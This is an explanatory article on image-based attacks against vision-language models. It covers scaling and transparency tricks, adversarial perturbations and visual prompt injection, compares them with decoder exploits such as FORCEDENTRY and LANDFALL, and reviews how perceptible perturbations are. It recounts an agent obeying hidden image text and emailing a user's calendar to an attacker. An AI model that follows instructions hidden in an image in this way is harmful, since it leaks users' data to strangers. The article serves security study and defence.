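# Image-based attacks on vision-language models that need no exploit code

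## How an image reaches a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. An attacker can alter an image so that the model picks up content that a person looking at the image does not notice. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes one such attack on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. A user gave it a harmless-looking picture, and hidden text became readable when the system shrank the picture for the model. The model followed the text and sent the user's Google Calendar data to an attacker's email address through a connected tool that did not require the user's confirmation.

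In such a case, the attacker prepares the image's data structure, meaning the stored colour values of its pixels and fields such as width, orientation or transparency. Researchers publish this work as alpha-channel attacks, image-scaling attacks, adversarial perturbations and visual prompt injection; "data-structure manipulation" is not an established name for it. The attacks act at different points on the path from file to model.

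### From the file to an array of numbers

An image file is a container. A PNG file, for example, consists of labelled blocks called chunks. The *PNG (Portable Network Graphics) Specification* (1996), from the web standards consortium W3C, requires a header, at least one chunk of image data and an end marker. The header comes first and holds 13 bytes: four each for width and height, and one each for bit depth, colour type, compression, filtering and interlacing. A program needs these fields to interpret the compressed data that follows.

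Photographs usually carry metadata as well. A phone held sideways often stores the pixels as the sensor delivered them and adds an orientation field, which other software should use to rotate the picture, to a metadata block called EXIF. Software that ignores the field loads the picture on its side. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026), a study of commercial image generators, reports that the researchers' own image loader accidentally ignored the field, which affected between 7% and 28% of the images in three pilot experiments.

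Most metadata never reaches the model. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, Claude does not receive any metadata from an image, and OpenAI states that its models do not process file names or metadata. A sentence typed into a photograph's comment field therefore does not influence these models by this route. But a metadata field can still affect the picture the model receives, since Anthropic's service corrects an image's orientation before processing it. Claude also uses only the first frame of an animation, so a person who watches the whole animation sees frames that the model does not.

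Decoding turns the compressed data into an array, which Vo's VLM textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) writes as height × width × channels. An ordinary colour image has three channels (red, green and blue), and each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

Some formats allow a fourth channel, called alpha, which stores how transparent each pixel is. Image viewers blend transparent pixels with the window's background, but 98 of the 100 image-recognition systems examined in *AlphaDog* (Xia and Chen, 2025) discarded the alpha channel.

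### From the array to image tokens

The next steps fit the array to the model. Together with decoding they make up the preprocessing. If the image has the wrong size, software resizes it, and each new pixel becomes a weighted sum of old ones:

y_i = Σ_j k_ij · x_j

Each new pixel value y_i is a weighted sum of the old pixel values x_j. The weights k_ij depend on the resizing method and the image's old and new sizes. In the common methods they do not depend on what the picture shows, so anyone who knows the method and the sizes can calculate the result in advance.

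The software then normalises each pixel value x, commonly as (x/255 − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are constants that belong to the encoder. With both at 0.5, black (0) becomes −1 and full brightness (255) becomes 1. Some pipelines also crop the image. *Attacks on Multimodal Models* (Iablochnikov and Rogachev, 2024) lists central alignment as a standard step between scaling and normalisation. The vision encoder, the part of the VLM that turns pixels into vectors, receives the resulting array.

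The encoder starts by cutting this array into square patches. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, train their models on images of 224 by 224 pixels with patches 14 pixels wide, which gives 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 patches in total. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. Together the patches hold 256 × 588 = 150,528 numbers, the same number as in the original array, so up to this point the encoder has only rearranged the values. It then multiplies each patch's 588 numbers by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch.

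These vectors pass through a stack of transformer layers. The encoder that Brown and colleagues use has 27 layers and about 0.4 billion parameters. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates every patch's vector with information from the other patches, so altering one corner of the image can change the vectors for patches elsewhere.

A projection then brings the vectors to the width that the language model uses. It can be a single matrix, as in the experiments of Brown and colleagues, or a small network. The resulting vectors, called image tokens, each stand for part of the image, and the language model processes them alongside the text. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* explains that PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google, joins the image tokens and the text tokens into one sequence. The difference that matters to an attacker is that a text token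 comes from a finite vocabulary, while an image token can be almost any vector that the encoder can produce, and slightly different pixels give a slightly different vector.

The language model writes its answer one token at a time. For each position it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary,

p(t_i | t_1, …, t_{i−1}, v)

where v stands for the image tokens and the t's for the text so far, including the user's question. Nothing in this expression marks v as material to describe and the text as instructions to follow. A model can learn that distinction in training, but the architecture does not enforce it.

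In many products, the path ends with an answer on a screen. In an agent, the model is also connected to tools that carry out its output as actions. The model writes a tool call, such as a request to send an email or click at a certain point, and ordinary software executes it. Agents that operate a computer also constantly take in images, because they work from screenshots. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a developer's own software has to shrink any screenshot that exceeds Claude's limits, since the service otherwise rejects it, and then convert the coordinates that Claude returns back to those of the real screen. Part of the preprocessing can therefore happen in code that the model's maker never sees.

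### How current models depart from the fixed-size scheme

*Steal the Patch Size* (2026) divides preprocessing into two common classes. Fixed-resolution models convert every image to a square of the same size. In dynamic-resolution models, the number of image tokens varies with the size of the image.

LLaVA-1.5, an open model, belongs to the fixed class: *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes how it pads an image to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. Google's Gemma 3 takes 896 by 896 pixels, cuts them into 4,096 patches and averages these down to 256 tokens, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out. Alibaba's Qwen series gave up the fixed size with Qwen2-VL, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), and *VTCBench* (2025) gives the formula for the newer Qwen3-VL: height times width, divided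 by 16 × 16 × 4. Claude uses one token for each block of 28 by 28 pixels, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra covers the image with patches of 32 by 32. Under these rules, one image of 896 by 896 pixels turns into the following:

| Model | Size after resizing | Pixels behind one token | Image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 × 336 | 14 × 14 | 576 |
| InternVL3.5 (single view) | 448 × 448 | 28 × 28 | 256 |
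| Gemma 3 | 896 × 896 | 56 × 56 | 256 |
| Qwen3-VL | 896 × 896 | 32 × 32 | 784 |
| Claude | 896 × 896 | 28 × 28 | 1,024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 896 × 896 | 32 × 32 | 784 (before a billing multiplier) |

Tiling is another way to handle large images. The software splits the picture into squares of, say, 448 by 448 pixels and encodes each separately, typically as 256 tokens. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) points out that patches in different tiles cannot influence each other inside the encoder. Only the language model combines information from different tiles. InternVL can also tile images, so the table specifies a single view.

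Larger limits have made resizing less frequent. Standard-tier Claude models shrink a full-HD screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels to 1456 by 819, but the screenshot keeps its size on Claude 4.7 and later, where Anthropic allows 4,784 tokens per image. Those newer models still shrink a 4K screenshot to 2576 by 1449. By default, GPT-6 Astra keeps an image's dimensions unless one side exceeds 65,535 pixels, and OpenAI rejects an image that needs more than 30,000 patches. However, a developer can choose a low-detail setting that fits the image into 512 by 512 pixels. For Gemma 4, the developer picks a budget between 70 and 1,120 tokens, which determines how far the image shrinks, according to Google's *Vision understanding*. The size of the image a model receives therefore depends on the application as well as the model. Trail of Bits also notes that fixed input sizes have become less common, but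 that the systems around a model may still scale images down.

Encoder designs are also changing. Most models start with an encoder already trained for another purpose, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 trains its encoder from scratch together with the language model. Some recent models have no separate encoder and feed the patches straight into the language model. Qwen3-VL keeps an encoder but adds features from three of the encoder's levels to the first three layers of the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). All these designs use a learned function to turn pixel values into vectors, so an attacker who controls the pixel values controls that function's input.

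### Two views of the same file

The presentation view is the image as a person sees it on a screen. The term comes from *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which uses it for the image before a system transforms it for the model. The model view is the array that the vision encoder receives. Both views come from the same file. A browser reads the orientation field, blends transparent pixels with the page behind them and draws the picture at the size the layout sets. The model's preprocessing may drop the transparency, shrink the picture to a different size and rescale its pixel values. The two results usually look alike, so no one has a reason to compare them.

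Users often could not compare the full-size image with the smaller one the model received. Gemini CLI showed no preview, and Trail of Bits found that Google's Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image while the model used the smaller one.

Resizing an image from 1920 by 1080 to 1456 by 819 reduces about 2.07 million pixels to 1.19 million, so many different originals must produce the same result. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) presents pairs of images that differ visibly, enough to change the right answer to a question, but become identical to the last bit after resizing. No model can tell such a pair apart, however long it reasons, because resizing removes the difference before the encoder starts. The paper's method could construct pairs for 17 of the 20 preprocessing configurations screened. Here the user can see a difference that never reaches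 the model, whereas in the Gemini CLI attack the model received text that the user could not see. Both are possible because different originals can resize to the same image.

An attacker can use the path in three places:

- **Fields that one route ignores.** If the viewer applies the transparency channel and the preprocessing discards it, one file holds two pictures.
- **Resizing.** Because the weights are predictable, an attacker can choose pixels that look like texture at full size and combine into something else in the smaller image.
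- **The encoder's response to pixel values.** Small changes spread over many pixels can move the image tokens a long way while the picture looks the same to a person.

Attacks that use ignored fields or resizing give the model a different picture from the one on the screen. Attacks aimed at the encoder can work even when the person and the model receive practically the same pixel values, because a trained network responds to those values differently from a human eye. A preview of the image as the model receives it would expose a second picture hidden in the transparency channel, but it would do little against a change that people can't see even in the preview.

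### Prompt injection and adversarial examples

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions placed in material it was only meant to process. For example, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the model obeys a line on the page addressed to it. *SoK* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on multimodal models, calls the injection indirect when the instruction arrives in outside content such as a web page or an email. It treats this as a problem of the whole system because the harm comes from what an agent then does. An image can carry such an instruction as plain lettering, as lettering too faint to notice, or as a pattern that turns into lettering during preprocessing. A model can read an instruction without acting on it. Zhao and colleagues made images whose hidden instruction four commercial VLMs reported in 58.75% of cases on average, after an extreme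 reduction to 64 by 64 pixels and counting only cases where the full-size image did not reveal the instruction. Web agents shown the images took the attacker's action about 4% of the time.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually by calculation, so that a model gets it wrong. In 2014 researchers showed that they could change pictures imperceptibly and make an image classifier label them all as ostriches. NVIDIA describes this result in its account of how the method carries over to VLMs. Given an image x, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that makes the model f give the wrong output for x + δ, without changing any single value by more than a limit ε, called the perturbation budget. Adversarial examples differ from prompt injection in that the image need not contain any words, but an attacker can combine the two by optimising a perturbation until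 the model behaves as if it had read an instruction. Unlike the older classifiers, which could only choose a wrong label from a fixed list, a VLM can produce any text, including a tool call.

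## What separates these attacks from software exploits

An exploit is an input that uses a flaw in software to make it do something its program does not allow. Malformed images have carried some of the most sophisticated exploits on record, but the picture that leaked a Gemini CLI user's calendar worked differently. This difference affects who can fix the problem and how.

### How a malformed image takes over a phone

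Citizen Lab (2021), a University of Toronto group that investigates digital surveillance, found a previously unknown exploit on a Saudi activist's phone. The phone was infected with Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. Citizen Lab named the exploit FORCEDENTRY and believes it had been in use since at least February 2021. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, then worked out how the exploit operates. An attacker needed only the victim's phone number or Apple username, and the victim did not have to click anything.

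The malicious file had a .gif extension but was a PDF containing data in JBIG2, a 1990s format for compressing black-and-white scans. Apple wanted GIFs in iMessage to loop forever, so the phone redrew every incoming file with a .gif extension before the user saw the message. The image library it used ignored the file name and identified the format from the content, which let strangers send files to more than 20 decoders.

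JBIG2 saves space by storing the shape of a letter once and pasting copies across the page. Before pasting, the decoder adds up the shapes that the file refers to, using a 32-bit counter. Such a counter starts again from zero once it passes its maximum:

stored count = true count mod 2^32

The file referred to so many shapes that their count overflowed and was stored as a small number. The decoder reserved memory for that small number, then began writing one 8-byte pointer for every shape in the true count. If the loop had kept running, it would have written more than 32 GB (2^32 × 8 bytes) and crashed. But the attackers had arranged the memory so that the first stray writes damaged the decoder's list of segments, which soon stopped the loop. The last few writes replaced the recorded height of the page with a very large number. The decoder uses that height to check that drawing stays on the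 page, so drawing commands could now read and change memory far outside the page.

JBIG2's drawing commands can combine pixels using the logical operations AND, OR, XOR and XNOR, which are enough to build any digital circuit. The attackers used over 70,000 commands to build a small computer inside the decoder, with registers and a 64-bit adder. It searched the phone's memory and ran the first steps of an escape from the sandbox that confined the process.

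LANDFALL, a family of Android spyware, reached Samsung phones in a similar way. Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described it in November 2025 after finding six image files that someone had uploaded to the malware-scanning site VirusTotal between July 2024 and February 2025. The file names suggested the images had arrived over WhatsApp. The files were in DNG, a format for raw camera images that can include a list of processing steps, called opcodes, for tasks such as correcting lens distortion.

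Google Project Zero (2025) traced the error to an opcode that adds a number to the values in chosen colour planes. The image had three planes, numbered 0 to 2, but the file specified plane 5,125, and Samsung's image library did not check that this plane existed. Each value takes two bytes and the image was a single pixel at that stage, so the addition landed 5,125 × 2 = 10,250 bytes past the start of the pixel data. The attackers could therefore choose both the number and where to add it. An ordinary photograph has a handful of opcodes, but one list in this file had 5,347, which together made the phone run a shell command. The command unpacked the LANDFALL spyware from a ZIP archive at the end of the same file. The spyware could record through the microphone, track the phone's location and copy photos, contacts and call logs.

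Unit 42 thinks the infection may have needed no action from the victim. Project Zero thinks the victim may have had to tap the picture, because WhatsApp is not meant to download images from unknown senders automatically.

### Comparing the two kinds of attack

| | Image exploit | Attack through a VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A programming error in the decoder | A learned response, often combined with a gap between presentation view and model view |
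| File | Malformed | Usually a valid image |
| Repeated attempts | The same error each time | Results vary |
| Privileges | Those of the attacked process, often followed by more | Those the agent already has |
| Traces | Changed memory, new files, new connections | The image and any record of the agent's actions |
| Numbering | A number for each flaw | A general risk category, and a number only where a particular product is at fault |
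| Repair | A software update | No faulty line in the model |

A strict format checker could have rejected the LANDFALL image because it referred to plane 5,125 in a picture with only three planes. The same checker would pass the Gemini CLI picture, which was an ordinary image with unusual pixel values.

Software exploits and image-based attacks on VLMs can both fail. A vulnerable decoder makes the same error every time it reads the malicious file, but Android's memory allocator shuffles the order of the blocks it hands out within each batch, so the LANDFALL attackers had to make enough allocations to predict the layout. In an attack through a VLM, resizing is just as predictable as the decoder's error, but the model's answer depends on the user's question, the model's version and usually some random sampling. Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can place the same image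 in front of many agents.

An exploit starts with the privileges of the program it hijacks. LANDFALL hijacked a Samsung system service with access to every image and video in the phone's media store, and the spyware carried a further component for loosening the phone's security policy. If the decoder runs in a sandbox, the attacker needs a second flaw to escape it. For its no-click attack on Google's Pixel 9, Google Project Zero (2026) looked for that second flaw in a driver that the sandboxed decoder could reach. An image that misleads an agent gives the attacker no new privileges, but the attacker doesn't need them if the agent can already read the user's calendar and send email.

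Exploits also leave evidence that investigators know how to look for. Unit 42 published file fingerprints for LANDFALL and the addresses of six control servers, although LANDFALL had gone undetected for months and its installation command deleted remains of earlier infections. After an attack through a VLM, the device's software is unchanged, and a fraudulent email request looks like any other request the agent makes. Investigators may have no evidence to examine unless the operator has kept the image and a log of the tool calls.

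Vulnerability databases also treat software exploits and prompt injection differently. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that gives each known flaw in a product its own number. FORCEDENTRY used CVE-2021-30860, and LANDFALL used CVE-2025-21042, which Samsung numbered in September 2025, five months after fixing the code. Prompt injection as a whole has no CVE number. OWASP, a nonprofit organisation for software security, ranks it first among risks to applications built on language models, under the label LLM01. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) attributes this rank to its high impact and the ease of reproducing it. The label refers to a type of risk rather than a specific product that someone could update.

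Individual products can still receive a CVE number when prompt injection has a concrete effect on them. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) gives the example of CVE-2024-5565, in which manipulated prompts led to the execution of SQL and Python code written by a model.

Samsung fixed its bug by correcting one sum and adding a check that the colour plane exists. Apple fixed the counter error in September 2021 and later restricted the formats that the GIF routine could reach. A developer whose VLM misreads a perturbed image has no faulty line of code to correct, because every multiplication ran as intended and the same weights produce good answers for other images. Retraining can change the response, but it also changes many others.

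Some of these attacks exploit the software around the model. For example, an image loader may discard transparency, so the model receives a different image from the one a person sees in an image viewer. The loader's developer can fix this by blending the transparent pixels as the viewer does. This is easier than changing the encoder's learned response to images, which other attacks exploit.

### Is it exploitation?

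The case for saying that these attacks are not exploits has three premises:

1. An exploit depends on a flaw, meaning that software does something its design rules out.
2. The image-handling software does what its design prescribes. The decoder reads a valid file, the resizer calculates its weighted sums and the encoder applies its weights.
3. The agent's tools carry out only calls that the program permits the model to make.

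If all three hold, no part of the system does anything its program does not allow, and the attack is not an exploit.

The most careful definition to test this against is in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, a 2017 paper by the security researcher Thomas Dullien. Exploit writers had talked about "weird machines" for years, and Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* calls the paper the most notable recent attempt to make the idea precise.

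Dullien starts from the machine the programmer meant to build, which has a set of permitted states and rules for moving between them. The real program emulates this intended machine on a general-purpose computer. The computer's state usually corresponds to an intended state or to a normal step between two of them. A bug or a hardware fault can put it into a state that corresponds to neither, which Dullien calls a weird state. The program then acts as a weird machine, applying its usual operations to a state they were never meant for, while the attacker's further inputs determine what happens next. Exploitation means bringing the program into a weird state and then steering it with inputs until it violates a security property of the intended machine.

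FORCEDENTRY fits this closely. A page with a false height corresponds to nothing in the JBIG2 design, and the 70,000 drawing commands are a program for the resulting machine. But an exploit does not have to include a whole computer. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) covers a later NSO attack that used the WebP image format, and reports that the attack did not contain the expected computer built from the format's features. Dullien's definition covers both cases because it requires only that the attacker violate a security property.

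Dullien's paper also shows that an exploit can succeed without running foreign code. It describes a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets, and an attacker who may flip a single bit in its memory. The attacker can extract a secret without knowing its password if the server keeps the pairs in a linked list, where each entry points to the next, but gains no significant advantage if the server keeps them in a plain array. In both versions the server runs only its own instructions, in an order its code allows. The absence of foreign code in an image attack is therefore weak evidence that the attack is not an exploit, although people sometimes cite it as a reason.

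Inputs can also program a neural network in a fairly literal sense. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) calculated a frame of pixels for each of six image classifiers and placed small pictures of white squares inside it. The classifiers had been trained to name animals and objects, but with the frame they counted the squares, with each of ten labels standing for a number. They counted correctly in 97.6% to nearly 100% of cases.

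Other frames made the same networks classify handwritten digits with 95% to 97.5% accuracy. Training one of the networks on adversarial examples, a standard defence, made almost no difference. With random weights instead of trained ones, accuracy fell to between 10% and 45% for five of the six networks, so most of the susceptibility came from what the networks had learned. The researchers compare their method to a weird machine but note that it gives no access to the host computer.

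Whether the second and third premises hold depends on how one defines the intended machine. If it is "apply these weights to this image and run the permitted tool calls", the software never leaves its intended states, and the argument holds. If it is "an assistant that sends email only when its user wants it to", the Gemini CLI attack violated a security property, and following the image's instructions was not part of the design. Dullien accepts that designers often leave their intentions unwritten, so his framework allows the second definition.

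Even on that reading, not every successful image attack would count. Dullien separates plain errors from those with security consequences. A perturbation that makes a model call a cat a dog is a plain error unless something important depends on the answer, while one that makes it send an email the user didn't ask for causes a clear violation. Sun and colleagues similarly class failures inside the model as safety failures and reserve the term "security" for the system around it.

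The narrower reading is more useful for deciding who should fix what, because it separates software that fails to enforce a rule from software that never had one. FORCEDENTRY got past an existing bounds check. In the Gemini CLI case, there was no check between the image's text and the email tool. That attack was still a serious security failure of the product, but it did not exploit a flaw in the sense that FORCEDENTRY did.

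### The confused deputy

The older security term "confused deputy" fits these attacks better than "software exploit". A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone with less authority tricks into using it on their behalf. In the Gemini CLI attack, the attacker had no access to the calendar or the email tool, but the assistant sent the tool a well-formed request that it was entitled to make.

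*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* recommends this reading. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote the article for security professionals who assume they already know the problem from databases. The NCSC published it on its website in December 2025.

In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language programs use to query databases, into a form field. A carelessly written program pastes the fragment into a query, and the database executes it. Prompt injection looks similar at first, because there too the attacker supplies data and the system treats it as an instruction. In David C's example, a recruitment system scores CVs with a language model, and a candidate hides text in their CV that instructs the model to approve the application.

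These attacks differ from software exploits in how completely developers can fix them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send instructions and data to the database separately so that it never executes what the user types. A language model has no such separation, so David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. Developers can mark untrusted text or train the model to ignore instructions in it, but these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed.

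Other work supports this diagnosis. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) traces the root cause to the use of natural language as data, instruction, evidence and plan all at once. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) compares prompt injection with cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs inside someone else's web page. Cross-site scripting depends on code syntax, so a filter can neutralise the few characters that have a special role. Prompt injection works through meaning, and a filter can't list every way of phrasing a request. For images, the list would also have to include every pattern of pixels that has the same effect on the model.

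A classic confused deputy can be fixed by having the program check whom it is acting for before it uses its authority. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they offer no reliable way to make that check. A tool call doesn't record whether the user's question or the image caused it. The article therefore advises developers to limit what the system can do, using ordinary software outside the model. It cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a party's privileges while processing that party's material. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's image couldn't open the user's calendar. David C suggests that a product that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

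*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers more hope of a lasting fix. It draws a formal analogy between prompt injection and the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its reserved memory. Computers keep code and data in the same memory, much as a model keeps instructions and data in the same space of vectors. Over about three decades, engineers responded to buffer overflows by marking memory as non-executable, randomising its layout and placing check values next to sensitive data. Attackers found ways around each measure, but the combination made attacks far harder. On this view, prompt injection, identified only around 2022, is at an early stage of the same process, and models might one day have separate channels for instructions and data. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) draws the same parallel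 and warns that defenders cannot win an arms race while the boundary between code and data is unclear.

The two sides agree that current models lack such a boundary but disagree about whether a future design could add one. The history of buffer overflows gives only limited reason for optimism. Processors fetch instructions and read data in separate operations, so engineers could block instruction fetches from memory that holds user data. A standard transformer processes the user's question and the image tokens through the same attention operations, which leaves no comparable place for a check. The surrounding software can identify which tokens came from an image, and a new architecture could start from that. For systems in use today, it is safer to follow David C's advice and assume that the model can be misled.

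### Four borderline cases

A file that overflows a parser is a software exploit, whatever the surrounding software does. LANDFALL attacked a Samsung service that exists to provide AI features, but no model had to interpret the picture for the attack to work. A malformed image could likewise attack a VLM service through a vulnerable image library without relying on the model, and updating the library would fix the vulnerability.

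Malware stored in an image's pixels is neither an exploit nor an attack on a model if a separate loader has to extract it, although it can accompany one. The loader, already running on the victim's computer, reads the hidden program out of the pixel values and starts it. The image only stores the program, so opening it in a viewer or showing it to a VLM does nothing. LANDFALL's ZIP archive was likewise inert until the exploit's command unpacked it.

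An image that makes an agent write and run a command is harder to classify, because the attacker ends up with code running on the victim's machine, as in a classic exploit. The classification depends on whether the developers gave the agent the ability to run commands. If they did, the attack is not an exploit, because the agent is a confused deputy using a tool as the program allows. Malicious image patches, which steer agents that work from screenshots, belong in the same category.

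If the developers wanted the model to produce only text or a chart, but the application runs any code in the output, the application itself has a flaw. CVE-2024-5565 is an example. McHugh and colleagues describe a related case at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, where a web page displayed the model's output without checking it, so a script in the output could run in the user's browser and read login tokens. In such cases, the input is a prompt injection and the model's output is the exploit. The developer can fix how the application handles the output even if nobody can fully prevent the prompt injection.

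Finally, someone might put up a plainly visible sign with an instruction on it, and an agent might obey. This is prompt injection through an image, but it doesn't depend on concealment, because nobody has manipulated the image's data and a person looking at the screen sees the same words as the model. Concealment and obedience are therefore separate problems. A developer who makes every hidden message visible gives the user a chance to notice it, but an agent working unattended may still follow it.

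## What it means for a change to be imperceptible

Papers on adversarial images routinely call their changes imperceptible, but they use the word for several different claims. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) made a VLM describe a military tank as an ambulance by changing pixel values by up to 5% of their range, or about 13 steps out of 255. The paper calls the altered picture "visually indistinguishable" from the original, but in a caption it calls the changes "hardly visible" and says a user would not notice them. It reports no tests of these claims with people.

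### Three claims and the evidence each needs

The strongest claim is that a change is undetectable, meaning that a person cannot tell the altered image from the original even side by side. Researchers can test this by showing people many such pairs and asking which image was altered. Guessing gives 50% correct answers on average, but a score near 50% does not prove that the change is undetectable, because a small study can easily miss a real difference.

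In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) call for an equivalence test. Researchers decide in advance how large a difference in ratings between real and altered images they will tolerate, then have to show that the actual difference is smaller. In their study, 346 people rated single images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and the tolerance was 0.2 points. All six attacks failed, and even the best left a gap of 1.1 points. The case for equivalence testing also applies to small perturbations, but the result itself does not, because these attacks recolour or regenerate parts of a picture.

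A weaker claim is that a change is unreadable, meaning that a person sees it but cannot tell how the model interprets it. To test this claim, researchers have to ask people what the change shows. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) instead asked 349 people to label altered handwritten digits. It found that most digits remained recognisable and concluded that people could not perceive the changes. That doesn't follow, since someone can see specks on a 4 and still call it a 4.

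Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 100 adversarial images of digits and asked which wrong digit a machine had classified each one as. 89% of participants beat chance. But Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, recalculated the average and found that participants matched the machine on only 16% of digits, against 11% for guessing. They also tested abstract patterns that a network labels as objects with high confidence. When all four answer choices shared the pattern's obvious features, such as an orange curve, participants agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. People can pick up a colour or a shape from such images, but they mostly cannot tell which label the network gives them.

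The weakest claim is that a change goes unnoticed in ordinary use. Testing it requires people doing a normal task with no reason to suspect the image. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) comes fairly close. It showed images one at a time to 130 people, who judged those with a conventional small perturbation "natural and realistic" 77.3% of the time. However, the question drew attention to the image's appearance, and the test included no unaltered photographs. People might have rejected some of those too.

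### Measuring the distance between two images

Many papers report a distance between the original and the altered image instead of testing people. The perturbation budget ε limits the maximum-change norm, which is the largest change to any single value:

‖δ‖∞ = max_i |δ_i| ≤ ε

This norm is the same whether one value changes by 8 steps or all of them do. The mean squared error (MSE) takes all n values into account, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) converts it to decibels, with higher numbers for more similar images:

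MSE = (1/n) Σ_i δ_i²

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

If every value shifts by d steps, the MSE is d² and the PSNR is 20 · log₁₀(255/d). Shifts of 4, 16 and 32 steps therefore give about 36, 24 and 18 dB. These are the lowest PSNRs possible under budgets of 4, 16 and 32. Most perturbations do not use the full budget at every pixel, so their PSNR is higher.

PSNR measures the size of each change but not its direction. Adding 16 to every value makes a picture slightly brighter and leaves its detail intact, while randomly adding 16 to some values and subtracting it from the rest covers the picture in grain. Both give 24 dB, as long as no value is clipped at 0 or 255.

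Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two images x and y window by window:

SSIM = [(2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)]

Here μ is the mean of a window, σ² is its variance, and σ_xy is the covariance between the two windows. C₁ and C₂ are small constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values up to 255, that keep the denominator away from zero. Identical windows score 1. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows.

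The formula helps to explain why one budget can be invisible on foliage and plain on a clear sky. Suppose a perturbation randomly adds or subtracts 8 steps. It leaves the mean of a window roughly unchanged and adds 64 to its variance, so that

SSIM ≈ (2σ_x² + C₂) / (2σ_x² + 64 + C₂)

In a patch of sky whose values typically vary by 2 steps, σ_x² is 4 and SSIM falls to 0.51. In foliage whose values vary by 40 steps, σ_x² is 1,600 and SSIM stays at 0.98. The PSNR is 30 dB in both. Changes are also harder for people to see in foliage than in sky, because strong detail masks weak detail near it. *VIP* (2025), a study of attacks that hide parts of an image from VLMs, also found that a fixed budget can make changes more visible in uniform regions. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) criticises earlier attacks for not modelling texture, edges and contrast in brightness.

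SSIM does not reliably measure what a human viewer would notice either. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average SSIM of 0.892 for its perturbations of up to 8 steps. Cropping two pixels and resizing the image scored lower, though hardly anyone would notice the change, because SSIM compares images position by position. The paper describes its own perturbation as small but sometimes perceptible on close inspection.

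Fazlija and colleagues combined eight automated measures of image quality, and the attack that people found most obvious got the best combined score. They also compared 15 measures that score an altered image against its original. Even the most consistent of these rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with human ratings.

### What people detect when they are looking

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. Each person saw ten photographs, each in its original form and perturbed with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps, for a total of 50 images. People mostly missed changes of 1 or 2 steps, but noticed 4-step changes more than half the time and 8-step changes over 80% of the time. They therefore became likely to notice a change at about the budget that *It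 Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) uses to replace what a VLM sees in an image.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) found much lower detection rates for its own attack, M-Attack-V2. Participants sorted 25 altered and 25 unaltered images and flagged 27.4% of the altered ones at 8 steps and 42% at 16. The two studies used different attacks, and Redgrave and Czajka's participants also saw examples of perturbed images beforehand and saw each bird in five versions, so they could compare images more easily.

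Participants missed most of the images altered by M-Attack-V2, but they could clearly see something in the others. They wrongly flagged only about 7% of the unaltered images in the 8-step test and 2% in the 16-step test. Each test had equal numbers of altered and unaltered images, so a flag was correct about 80% of the time at 8 steps and 95% at 16.

In a second test, ten people saw 40 images from four attacks, all with a budget of 16 steps, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed:

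| Attack | Typical change (root mean square, share of full range) | Images picked |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 5.7% | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 6.1% | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 4.4% | 32% |
| M-Attack | 3.7% | 30% |

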